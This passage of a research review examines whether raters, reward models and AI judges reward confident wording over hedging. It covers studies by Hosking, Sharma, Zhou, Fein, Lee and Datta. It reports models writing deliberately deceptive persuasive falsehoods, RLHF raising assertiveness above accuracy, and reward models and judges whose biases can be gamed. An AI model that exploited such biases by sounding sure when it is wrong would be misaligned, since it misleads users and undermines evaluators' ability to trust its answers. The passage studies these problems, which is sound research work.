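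The study also found direct evidence that raters marked errors that weren't there. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the other one over 97% of the time. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and then find errors to match it. If so, a confident opening might lead raters to miss errors, just as irrelevance leads them to see false ones, though the attention check did not test this.

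Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't establish causation, since people may find good answers more assertive. The hidden instructions help a little in separating cause from effect, because the researchers chose the tone before anyone scored the answers. Hesitant answers scored lowest, and assertive ones scored slightly above baseline. But the hesitant answers were also shorter and more often refusals, so people may have marked them down for missing content.

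At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat was the most assertive of the models compared, and Command 52B was the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality. The evidence is weak because the two models also differ in size, training data and developer. Two of the study's three researchers worked at Cohere. The comparison does show that a model can score well without sounding especially sure.

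### Choosing a convincing wrong answer

If raters miss errors, they should sometimes choose a false answer over a true one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when seen from space. For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph refuting it and one defending it. The researchers told the model to make the false paragraph subtly deceptive, generated 4,096 versions of it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

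Five crowdworkers then chose the better answer in each pair, under instructions not to look anything up. They usually chose the true one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Difficulty was measured by the probability that Anthropic's model Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also became less reliable on harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, it scored the false paragraph above the refutation 45% of the time. When the truthful alternative was a bare reply such as "That seems wrong to me", it scored the false paragraph higher 95% of the time. The bare reply differed from the false paragraph in length and detail as well as tone, so this comparison shows little about the effect of confidence alone.

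The same limit applies to the human choices, because both paragraphs in a pair came from a model that was trying to persuade, and nothing required the false one to sound surer. The experiment shows that a well-written case for a falsehood can win over readers who can't check it. Flattery doesn't explain this, because the crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions.

Annotators rarely see falsehoods as carefully made as those Sharma and colleagues used. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three existing collections of human preferences and found that the chosen answers were only slightly more validating of the user on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues therefore come closer to showing what a skilled deceiver could get past raters than how often raters now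 reward false agreement.

Expertise and tools don't remove the problem. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared answers from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with accepted human answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions. They then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to rate both kinds of answer without being told which was which. The programmers could run code and read documentation, but could not search Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions.

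The programmers failed to recognise the incorrect answers 39% of the time. This figure measures how people judged particular wrong answers, which the shares in the table of error rates don't. The two can't be compared directly, because programmers can test code and because wrong answers were much more common here, at five of ChatGPT's eight. On average, the programmers rated the human answers as more correct, giving them 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Still, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and in 77% of those cases it was wrong.

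Seven of the 12 participants said afterwards that clear, thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Tone may have contributed. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 10% fewer tentative words than the human writers and 13% more of the words that a standard dictionary links to confidence and influence. It did not use significantly more words of certainty, such as "always". But Kabir and colleagues did not vary tone on its own, and ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in length, politeness and formatting.

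Six participants blamed a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking an error in it. With only 12 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

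## Do raters prefer confidence, or dislike hedging?

A rater who picks the more confident of two answers may like confidence or dislike hedging. The difference matters in training, because the first preference would teach an assistant to add "definitely", and the second would teach it to drop "I think". A correlation between assertiveness and quality, such as the 0.68 that Hosking and colleagues found, can't distinguish these preferences, since an answer may seem assertive just because it has no hedges.

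### Hedges and strengtheners in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap looked for both a preference for confidence and a dislike of hedging. They collected 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges from the phrases chatbots used to express how certain they were. They then marked which texts contained either kind of phrase in four datasets of paired texts: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, OpenAI's summaries with feedback, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

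| Texts containing | Among chosen texts | Among rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against hedges but not towards certainty. Strengtheners were slightly more common in the texts annotators rejected than in those they chose. When a plain text competed with a strengthened one, annotators chose the plain text 9% more often. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

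The gaps are statistically significant but small. In 10,000 pairs, about 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen ones would contain a hedge. If no pair had a hedge in both texts, annotators picked the hedged text 47% of the time. If 200 pairs did, annotators picked the hedged text in 45% of the pairs where only one text had a hedge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 47% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12, while a gap of 1 would mean the hedged text was picked 27% of the time. Fewer than one pair in ten contains a hedge, so a dislike of hedging could not have affected the choice in the rest.

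The evidence for a penalty specific to hedges is even weaker. Annotators preferred plain texts to both hedged and strengthened texts by the same 9%, so that comparison shows no preference for "I'm certain" over "I'm not sure". However, hedged texts lost to strengthened texts in direct comparisons, and hedges were 12% more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, compared with 8% for strengtheners. Phrase matching also has limits, because a summary may correctly include "maybe" when the person it summarises was unsure.

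### Why dropping a hedge is enough to sound sure

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people interpret these phrases, using a trivia game about capital cities. They chose the hardest questions from the quiz site Sporcle so that few players would know the answers. An AI agent called Marvin offered help.

In the first experiment, 25 people in the United States each saw 106 questions with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and no city named. They chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later. They relied on 89% of replies with strengtheners, 86% of plain ones and about 10% of hedged ones. Removing a hedge therefore raised reliance by 77 percentage points, while adding a strengthener to a plain reply raised it by three, so an assistant can sound certain just by leaving out its doubts.

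The effect of a hedge depended heavily on its wording. The table shows the share of players who relied on each of some of the phrases. There were 25 players, so each accounts for four percentage points.

| Marvin's opening | Players who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
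| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

People disagreed most about phrases that express moderate confidence. If an assistant uses "I think it's" to warn readers, only about half of them will take it as a warning.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half the answers were wrong, so players could gain points overall only by using Marvin's wording to decide when to trust it. Their score didn't affect their pay. To exclude spammers, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

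For one group, Marvin sounded confident whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. These players made the right choice in 66% of those rounds, then in 98% once the wording became reliable. For a third group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, each naming a country's largest city other than the capital. These players made the right choice in 76% of those rounds but only 86% of the next 30, even though the wording was reliable by then. They also relied on 9% of Marvin's hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the comparison group.

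Zhou and colleagues describe the third group as overreliant because they accepted 73% of the confident errors, but players who could judge only by tone did best by relying on every confident answer. About two thirds of the confident answers in the early rounds were correct, so relying on one earned a third of a point on average, while looking it up earned nothing. The clearer harm came later, when players had become less able to use a signal that was now trustworthy. Annotators seldom get the feedback that let the other groups learn, so their position is closer to that of the players who saw only Marvin's opening words.

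### Reward scores, and models before and after RLHF

The open-source project OpenAssistant had trained a reward model on the four datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, paired with openings like Marvin's, and averaged its scores over 183 such pairs.

| Wording | Players who relied on it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 89% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 10% | −1.86 |

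Players treated plain and strengthened replies almost alike, but the reward model scored plain ones 3.2 points higher. Hedged replies came last on both measures. The reward gaps are far larger than the preferences in the datasets would suggest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies implies that 99.7% of raters would choose the plain one, but the annotators only slightly preferred it. The test may have exaggerated the gap, because the reward model was trained on whole texts and the test used fragments that stop before naming a city.

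To test whether trained models show the same pattern, the researchers then gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chat models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 different prompts. The models used a hedge or strengthener in about 5% of answers when given the question alone, and in 65% when the prompt asked them to express certainty or doubt. Averaged over all the prompts except the bare question, 20% of answers had strengtheners and 14% had hedges. Only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and the 25% expected from guessing.

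To find where in training this began, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models. For the GPT-3 family, they tested the original model, a version fine-tuned on written examples and a version trained with RLHF. For Llama 2, they compared the original models with the chat versions. The models used more hedges than strengtheners before RLHF, and this reversed afterwards.

That seems to contradict the datasets, where annotators didn't favour strengtheners. Both findings could hold if training removes hedges faster than strengtheners, because strengtheners would then become the majority without any reward for certainty. But the researchers didn't train a model on the four datasets to see whether the reversal followed. Llama 2's chat versions had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 family gives any sign of which stage was responsible.

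### Public votes and controls for style

Votes from the public look a little more like a taste for confidence. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. For each pair, a language model picked the answer that showed a given trait more, such as making more confident statements. The researchers then checked how often voters had preferred that answer. They summarised the result as

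$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

where $p$ is the share of cases in which the voter chose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the labelling model could pick one answer over the other.

| The answer that | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
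| acknowledges its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

A strength of 0.10 means that voters chose the more confident answer 55% of the time if every pair differed in confidence. If only half the pairs differed, voters chose the more confident answer in 60% of those pairs. A strength of −0.05 for admitted uncertainty could likewise mean a stronger dislike than the number suggests. If only a quarter of pairs differed in admitted uncertainty, voters chose the more uncertain answer in 40% of those pairs.

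The positive figure for confidence doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues. A model asked which of two answers is more confident will probably choose a plain answer over a hedged one, so a dislike of hedging could produce both figures. Confident answers may also be right more often, and voters favoured correct answers about as much as confident ones. Findeis and colleagues stress that their measure shows correlation, not what voters meant to reward.

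Formatting makes these votes harder to interpret, since a hedged answer may also be shorter or have fewer headings. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes how Arena.ai, which runs the leaderboard built on these votes, handles this. Its style control extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)]}}$$

Here $r$ is a model's rating, $z$ lists four features of its answer (length, headers, list items and bold text), and $\gamma$ holds the estimated effect of each feature on votes. The controlled ratings show which model voters would prefer if the two answers had the same style. They have been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

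In 137,113 comparisons on compar:IA, a French public voting site, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that controlling for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. By comparison, if annotators choose hedged texts 47% of the time, a hedged text's odds of winning are about 12% worse than even, so hedging lowers an answer's odds somewhat less than having one standard deviation less bold text does.

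Neither Arena.ai's four features nor the French study's measures of formatting, length and lexical diversity include hedging. A model that wins votes by dropping hedges therefore keeps most of that gain in its controlled rating. Analysts could add a count of hedges as a fifth feature and see whether raters still penalize hedging when length and formatting are equal.

### Labellers who were told to reward humility

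InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, could "overly hedge" on simple questions, according to Ouyang and colleagues, who trained it. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several factors and possible outcomes. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The reward model would then have learned the labellers' preference for hedged answers, and training would have passed it on to InstructGPT.

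This is only a suspicion, because Ouyang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the fault and didn't measure how often it happened. Still, another of their tests points the same way. When a prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state falsehoods confidently, so RLHF doesn't by itself make a model bolder.

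Their instructions also warned against unwarranted doubt, at least for the final evaluations. If asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a model should reject the false premise and not reply that "It's not totally clear". Labellers thus had to tell honest uncertainty from evasion, which in this example required knowing that she never went to jail.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) makes that distinction explicit in an annotation prompt for scoring whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The prompt counts words such as "probably" as signs of uncertainty and treats an answer without any as confident, just as Marvin's players read plain statements as confident. Answers earn credit if they are correct and confident, or if they contain small mistakes but specify where they might be wrong. Answers with mistakes and only vague doubt earn less. But evaluators must know whether an answer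 is right to apply this rule, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters often don't know.

Instructions may therefore determine whether raters reward or penalise hedges. It is harder to explain why InstructGPT hedged too much while the RLHF-trained GPT-3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested favoured strengtheners. OpenAI may have changed its instructions or its data, and the two teams also used different prompts and counted different things. The pumpkin answer hedges mainly by listing possibilities, while Zhou and colleagues looked for set phrases. In research on flattery, *From Preference Data to Personalization* similarly concludes that the pressure to agree with users varies in size, and even direction, with the validity of the user's claim, the subject and the way the annotators worked.

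### When a hedge deserves to lose

Rating an answer lower for hedging is a bias only if the hedge was useful, and many hedges are not. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies that found models' hedging limited and their vocabulary for uncertainty inconsistent. In one study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was serious or the user sounded anxious, so their wording depended more on the situation and the user's mood than on the evidence. Annotators who see the same disclaimer at the end of many answers have good reason to ignore it.

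Random hedges can lower players' scores when a model is usually right. In the trivia game, relying on a model that is 90% accurate earns an average of 0.8 points per answer, and a player who looks up every hedged answer gives up that gain each time.

Hedges are very useful when they track accuracy. In the multiple-choice tests, only 32% of hedged answers were right, so a player who relied on all of them would lose an average of 0.36 points per answer, while one who looked them up would lose nothing. Where hedges appear matters more than how many there are. In the puzzle study *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, the hedges that helped people spot wrong moves had been placed with knowledge of which moves were wrong. Hedges triggered by the model's own measured uncertainty were about as frequent but less helpful, and that uncertainty was only weakly related to mistakes.

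A judge who knew all the answers would prefer a direct answer to a hedged one exactly when the direct answer was right. If 53% of the confident answers are right, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, this judge would choose the hedged answer 47% of the time. Real annotators also chose hedged texts about 47% of the time, if few pairs had hedges on both sides. The match is partly luck, since the figures come from different tasks, but it shows that a gap of this size doesn't prove bias.

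Wrong answers are the useful test, because an informed judge would choose the hedged version over the direct one. The dataset comparison doesn't separate out wrong answers because it doesn't record which texts were correct.

Raters can prefer a confident wrong answer without disliking hedging. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reasonably choose "It's Sydney" over a hedged version. If missed errors are the main reason raters penalize honest hedges, helping them find errors would work better than teaching them to value humility.

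### Whether the preference is there at all

Raters may not have a settled attitude towards hedging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't record a genuine preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

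Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating process and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

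A case closer to hedging is a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one annotator scored 87 and later 54. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on which reading came to mind. A hedge can also be read two ways, because "I'm not sure" may sound honest or ignorant. Instructions to reward humility would bring the honest reading to mind, which might explain how they could reverse the preference.

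This is an analogy, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test hedges. The 44 cases also aren't evidence of how common such instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They drew the cases from a larger set of 683 similar pairs, of which 136, or 20%, differed by 15 points or more. They also decided the categories themselves, largely by judging whether the content gave people any basis for a preference. They accept that many comparisons, especially between clearly good and bad answers, probably reflect stable views.

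Their argument changes how to read a small average. If 94% of raters had no view on hedges and chose at random, while 6% always rejected them, hedged texts would win 47% of the time. The average would be the same if every rater had a slight dislike of hedges and chose hedged texts 47% of the time. A developer could address the first case by identifying the few raters who always reject hedges, but the second would call for different instructions or a different task. Telling the two cases apart requires several judgements from the same people, and Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, to save money.

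Averaging over more raters may not solve the problem either. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Their errors were mostly in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. No comparable analysis shows whether less consistent raters favor or penalize hedging.

### The strongest claims about RLHF and truth

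Some writers treat the preference for confidence as a settled fact. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth, and likens this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech produced to make an impression without regard for the facts. DeVilling claims that human raters "consistently prefer" fluent, assertive text to hedged text, and that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes a model towards it.

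DeVilling's claim that raters consistently prefer confident answers is too strong. Annotators in the four datasets chose hedged texts nearly half the time, and voters on Chatbot Arena probably favoured confident answers 55% or 60% of the time. DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and offers no new measurements, so the claim depends on earlier work.

Raters reward accuracy as well as confidence. Chatbot Arena voters favoured more factually correct answers with a strength of 0.11, about the same as for confidence. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to predict which answers annotators had preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, annotators favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful ones. InstructGPT also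 did slightly but significantly better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, and made up information less often in tasks such as summarisation.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, in which raters reward accuracy when they can recognize it. Training therefore encourages accuracy most where errors are obvious and least where a false claim sounds right and takes effort to check.

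DeVilling's distinction between calibration and humility also holds. Even if a model's internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, nobody can tell which answers to doubt when each one reads "The answer is X". The trivia game supports this, since players relied on plain statements 86% of the time even though Marvin didn't claim to be certain in them. Developers who check only a model's internal probabilities would miss this problem.

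## Reward models and AI judges prefer unhedged answers

Annotators choose hedged texts only slightly less often than plain ones, but a reward model trained on their choices can develop a much stronger preference for plain texts. So can AI judges, which are language models that developers prompt to score or compare answers in place of people. Developers use these judges to rank assistants and label training data, so an assistant can pick up a judge's preference for certain wording even if no human rater shares it.

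### How a model's preference can outgrow its raters'

A reward model can learn to penalise hedges even if its raters don't. Suppose raters always pick a right answer over a wrong one and otherwise choose at random. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong. If hedged and unhedged answers with those error rates are paired at random, the hedged answer is the only right one in 14% of pairs and the only wrong one in 38%. Including the random choices, it wins 38% of the time. A reward model that can detect hedges but not factual errors will learn to score unhedged answers about 0.49 higher, and it will apply that penalty to correct hedged answers too.

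Ranking answers by score enlarges a small gap further. The annotators' choices imply a gap of 0.12, which means they preferred the plain text only 53% of the time. But if two answers are otherwise equal, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the plain version every time.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much reward models' preferences differ from people's on five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. The researchers ran the same kind of pairs through four reward models, all trained on 80,000 preference pairs in the Skywork collection.

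People slightly avoided the features that a strong reward model favoured. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the model's. For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models magnified small imbalances in their training data, and they checked 2,500 training pairs for such imbalances. When only one text in a pair had jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which could have taught the models to favor jargon. This explanation doesn't fit the models' preference for vague answers. When only one text was vague, according to the researchers' automatic labels, annotators had chosen it only about 4% of the time, yet the reward models picked the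 vague version of an answer in about 61% of the test pairs. This preference may come from the language models that the reward models were built on, or from some other feature that vague answers tend to share. In the paper's printed example, for instance, the vague answer is also a bulleted list.

List formatting shows another difficulty in comparing reward models with people. Annotators chose the formatted text in 65.5% of the relevant training pairs. In test pairs that differed only in formatting, the reward models chose it 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The higher rate therefore reflects a stronger human preference when nothing else differs, rather than exaggeration by the models. People may also dislike hedges more when nothing else differs, so the 47% win rate of hedged texts in ordinary preference data could understate that dislike.

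Hedging wasn't one of the five features, and it is different from vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many unspecific claims where a good answer would make a few specific ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, a vague answer might say that energy is used and substances are transformed. This is true and sounds sure, and it gives a rater nothing to mark as wrong, whereas a hedged answer makes a claim that a rater can check. A reward model that favours vague answers and penalises hedged ones therefore rewards an assistant for avoiding errors without telling the reader what is uncertain.

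### Hedged answers under five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedging directly in *One Bias After Another*. They took questions with known answers from four collections, covering school mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. They wrote each answer in a direct version, which began "The answer is", and a hedged version, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They expected a sound reward model to rank the four combinations of correct or incorrect answers and direct or hedged wording as an informed judge would rank the four answers about Australia's capital.

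Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the oldest came from OpenAssistant, which made the reward model that scored Marvin's openings unevenly. The table averages the results over the four collections. A sound model with full knowledge of the answers would score 100% in the first two columns of figures.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) |
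|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen) | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Qwen) | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, 8 billion (Llama) | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, 8 billion (Llama) | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. For the larger Qwen-based model, accuracy fell from about 76% to 53%, close to chance. Three of the five models scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. Accuracy fell least for OpenAssistant's model, but that model was already near chance, choosing the right answer only about half the time without hedges.

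A reward model's preference for direct answers could be justified if it applied only when the model identified those answers as right. Fein and colleagues therefore separated questions by whether a model had ranked the direct answers correctly. The Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of the right answer on every mathematics question, whether or not it had ranked the direct answers correctly. The AllenAI model came closer to the justified pattern on one collection, PlausibleQA, where it preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5% when it had not. This was also the only case in which a model usually scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct one.

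In another test, adapted from one by Leng and colleagues, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They then measured the correlation between the preferred label and the model's own success in picking the right answer. It was 0.001 for OpenAssistant's model, 0.068 and 0.182 for the two Qwen-based ones, 0.271 for AllenAI's and 0.350 for the Llama-based Skywork model. A correlation of zero means that the preferred label doesn't indicate whether the model can answer the question.

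The Llama-based Skywork model did best on this test, although it had the second-largest penalty for hedging. It seems to have had some information about which answers were doubtful, but this hardly affected how it scored a sentence that began "I'm not entirely sure". The researchers removed most of the penalty by editing the models' internal activations, which suggests that the models represent hedging in a fairly simple way.

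These results come from adding one stock phrase to very short answers. The phrase is also a strong hedge. Far fewer trivia players relied on Marvin after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" than after "I think it's", so a milder hedge might lower scores less. Length could also explain part of the effect, because the four newer models scored long-winded mathematics solutions lower than concise ones. But those solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, and the hedge added only seven words.

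### Early tests of AI judges

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). They built a test called EMBER from answers that people had already marked as right or wrong, and had a language model insert strengtheners or hedges without changing the content. They drew these phrases from the 20 most common of each kind in chatbot output, in proportion to their frequency. The five judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.

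In one part, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark as correct or incorrect. Among the correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain ones, 91.2% of those with a strengthener and 73.7% of those with a hedge. The smaller Llama model accepted 95.0% of the plain answers but only 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than the plain ones. Most judges favored plain answers, then strengthened ones, then hedged ones, the same order as in OpenAssistant's reward scores for openings like Marvin's.

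In the other part, judges had to pick the right answer from a pair. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both answers were plain. Its accuracy fell to 88.3% when only the right answer was hedged and rose to 96.2% when only the wrong one was. The smaller Llama model's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8% when only the right answer was hedged.

Lee and colleagues also had three people mark 100 answers in each style. The markers' accuracy was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The researchers conclude that human judges aren't biased against hedges, but these judges only had to say whether each answer matched a reference answer they were shown. Annotators who compare answers without a reference have more reason to rely on tone, so the result doesn't contradict the small bias against hedges in preference data.

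A final experiment used open-ended instructions, where both answers or neither might be right. The larger Llama model preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that rate fell to 22.8%. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, was much better.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

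Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tried to extend these findings to other languages and arrived at a different account. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, starts from 320 short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They wrote every answer in an assertive and a hedged form in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, which mixes Hindi with English, for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was always given a reference answer.

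When the judge marked one answer at a time, tone made almost no difference. It was right on 99.8% of the items in both styles, and it accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors were unrelated to tone and came from a single question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

The judge then compared answers in pairs and could declare a tie. Each row of the table covers 1,280 pairs.

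| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Tone almost never changed the judge's choice when one answer was visibly more correct. But when both answers were right, tone decided nearly every pair, even though the prompt asked which answer was more correct and allowed a tie. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) similarly reports that signs of confidence changed AI judges' choices between identical summaries. The judges' written explanations also changed, so reading them may not reveal the bias.

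The format matters because the two tasks use the same assessment differently. Suppose a judge rates an answer's quality as $q$ and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if it sounds sure. Marking one answer at a time, the judge accepts it if the total exceeds some threshold $\tau$, so the bonus changes the verdict only when

$$q \le \tau < q + \delta$$

The bonus rarely matters when a short answer is checked against a reference, because a matching answer scores far above the threshold and a contradictory one far below it. When two equally good answers are compared, any bonus above zero decides the result. Datta and Baitalik cite Jeong and colleagues, who argue that comparing answers encourages judges to rely on conspicuous superficial differences.

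This also helps to reconcile the results with EMBER, where GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged answers when it marked them one at a time but only five when it judged them in pairs. EMBER's pairs always contained one right and one wrong answer, so the judge could go by correctness as well as tone, as in the last row of the table. Its single answers were often harder to mark. One dated a custom to the early 20th century when the reference gave the 1930s, and people had counted it as right. Some of EMBER's hedges were also heavier, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably read as a failure to answer.

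Pairs in which both answers were wrong are again the better test of bias, because choosing the assertive answer when both are right isn't a mistake in itself. GPT-4o-mini rated 89% of the pairs with two wrong answers as ties, but it chose the assertive answer in 79% of the rest.

The effect on training could be large even where each choice is defensible. A strong assistant will often produce two right answers, and a judge like this one would almost always choose the one with firmer wording. If each tie counts as half a win for either side, the judge's choices among right answers imply a Bradley–Terry gap of about 6.5, compared with 0.12 for the annotators. A reward model fitted to such labels would learn to penalise hedges heavily. It wouldn't learn when a hedge is deserved, because pairs of right answers include no cases where the hedge was useful. Scoring answers one at a time doesn't protect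 a reward model as it protected GPT-4o-mini, because training an assistant depends on the differences between scores.

### How the pilot result disappeared

Datta and Baitalik had first run a pilot with 80 items built from five questions. Even when marking answers one at a time, the judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers (19 of 20) but only 60% of the correct hedged ones (12 of 20). The researchers read the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added automatic checks for problems such as missing fields, duplicates and text in the wrong script. After these changes, the gap disappeared when the judge marked answers one at a time, but the judge still preferred assertive answers when comparing pairs. Leaving out the 101 items that the new checks had flagged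 did not change either result.

They call the pilot effect largely an artefact of how they built the items. But the final benchmark also had 64 times as many questions, so part of the change may have come from replacing five unrepresentative questions. Either way, a clumsy hedge can make a model seem biased against hedging. This problem could affect any test that adds doubt with a fixed phrase, including the one used on the five reward models, although an ordinary English sentence is less likely to confuse a model than a faulty Hindi one.

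### Longer answers and newer judges

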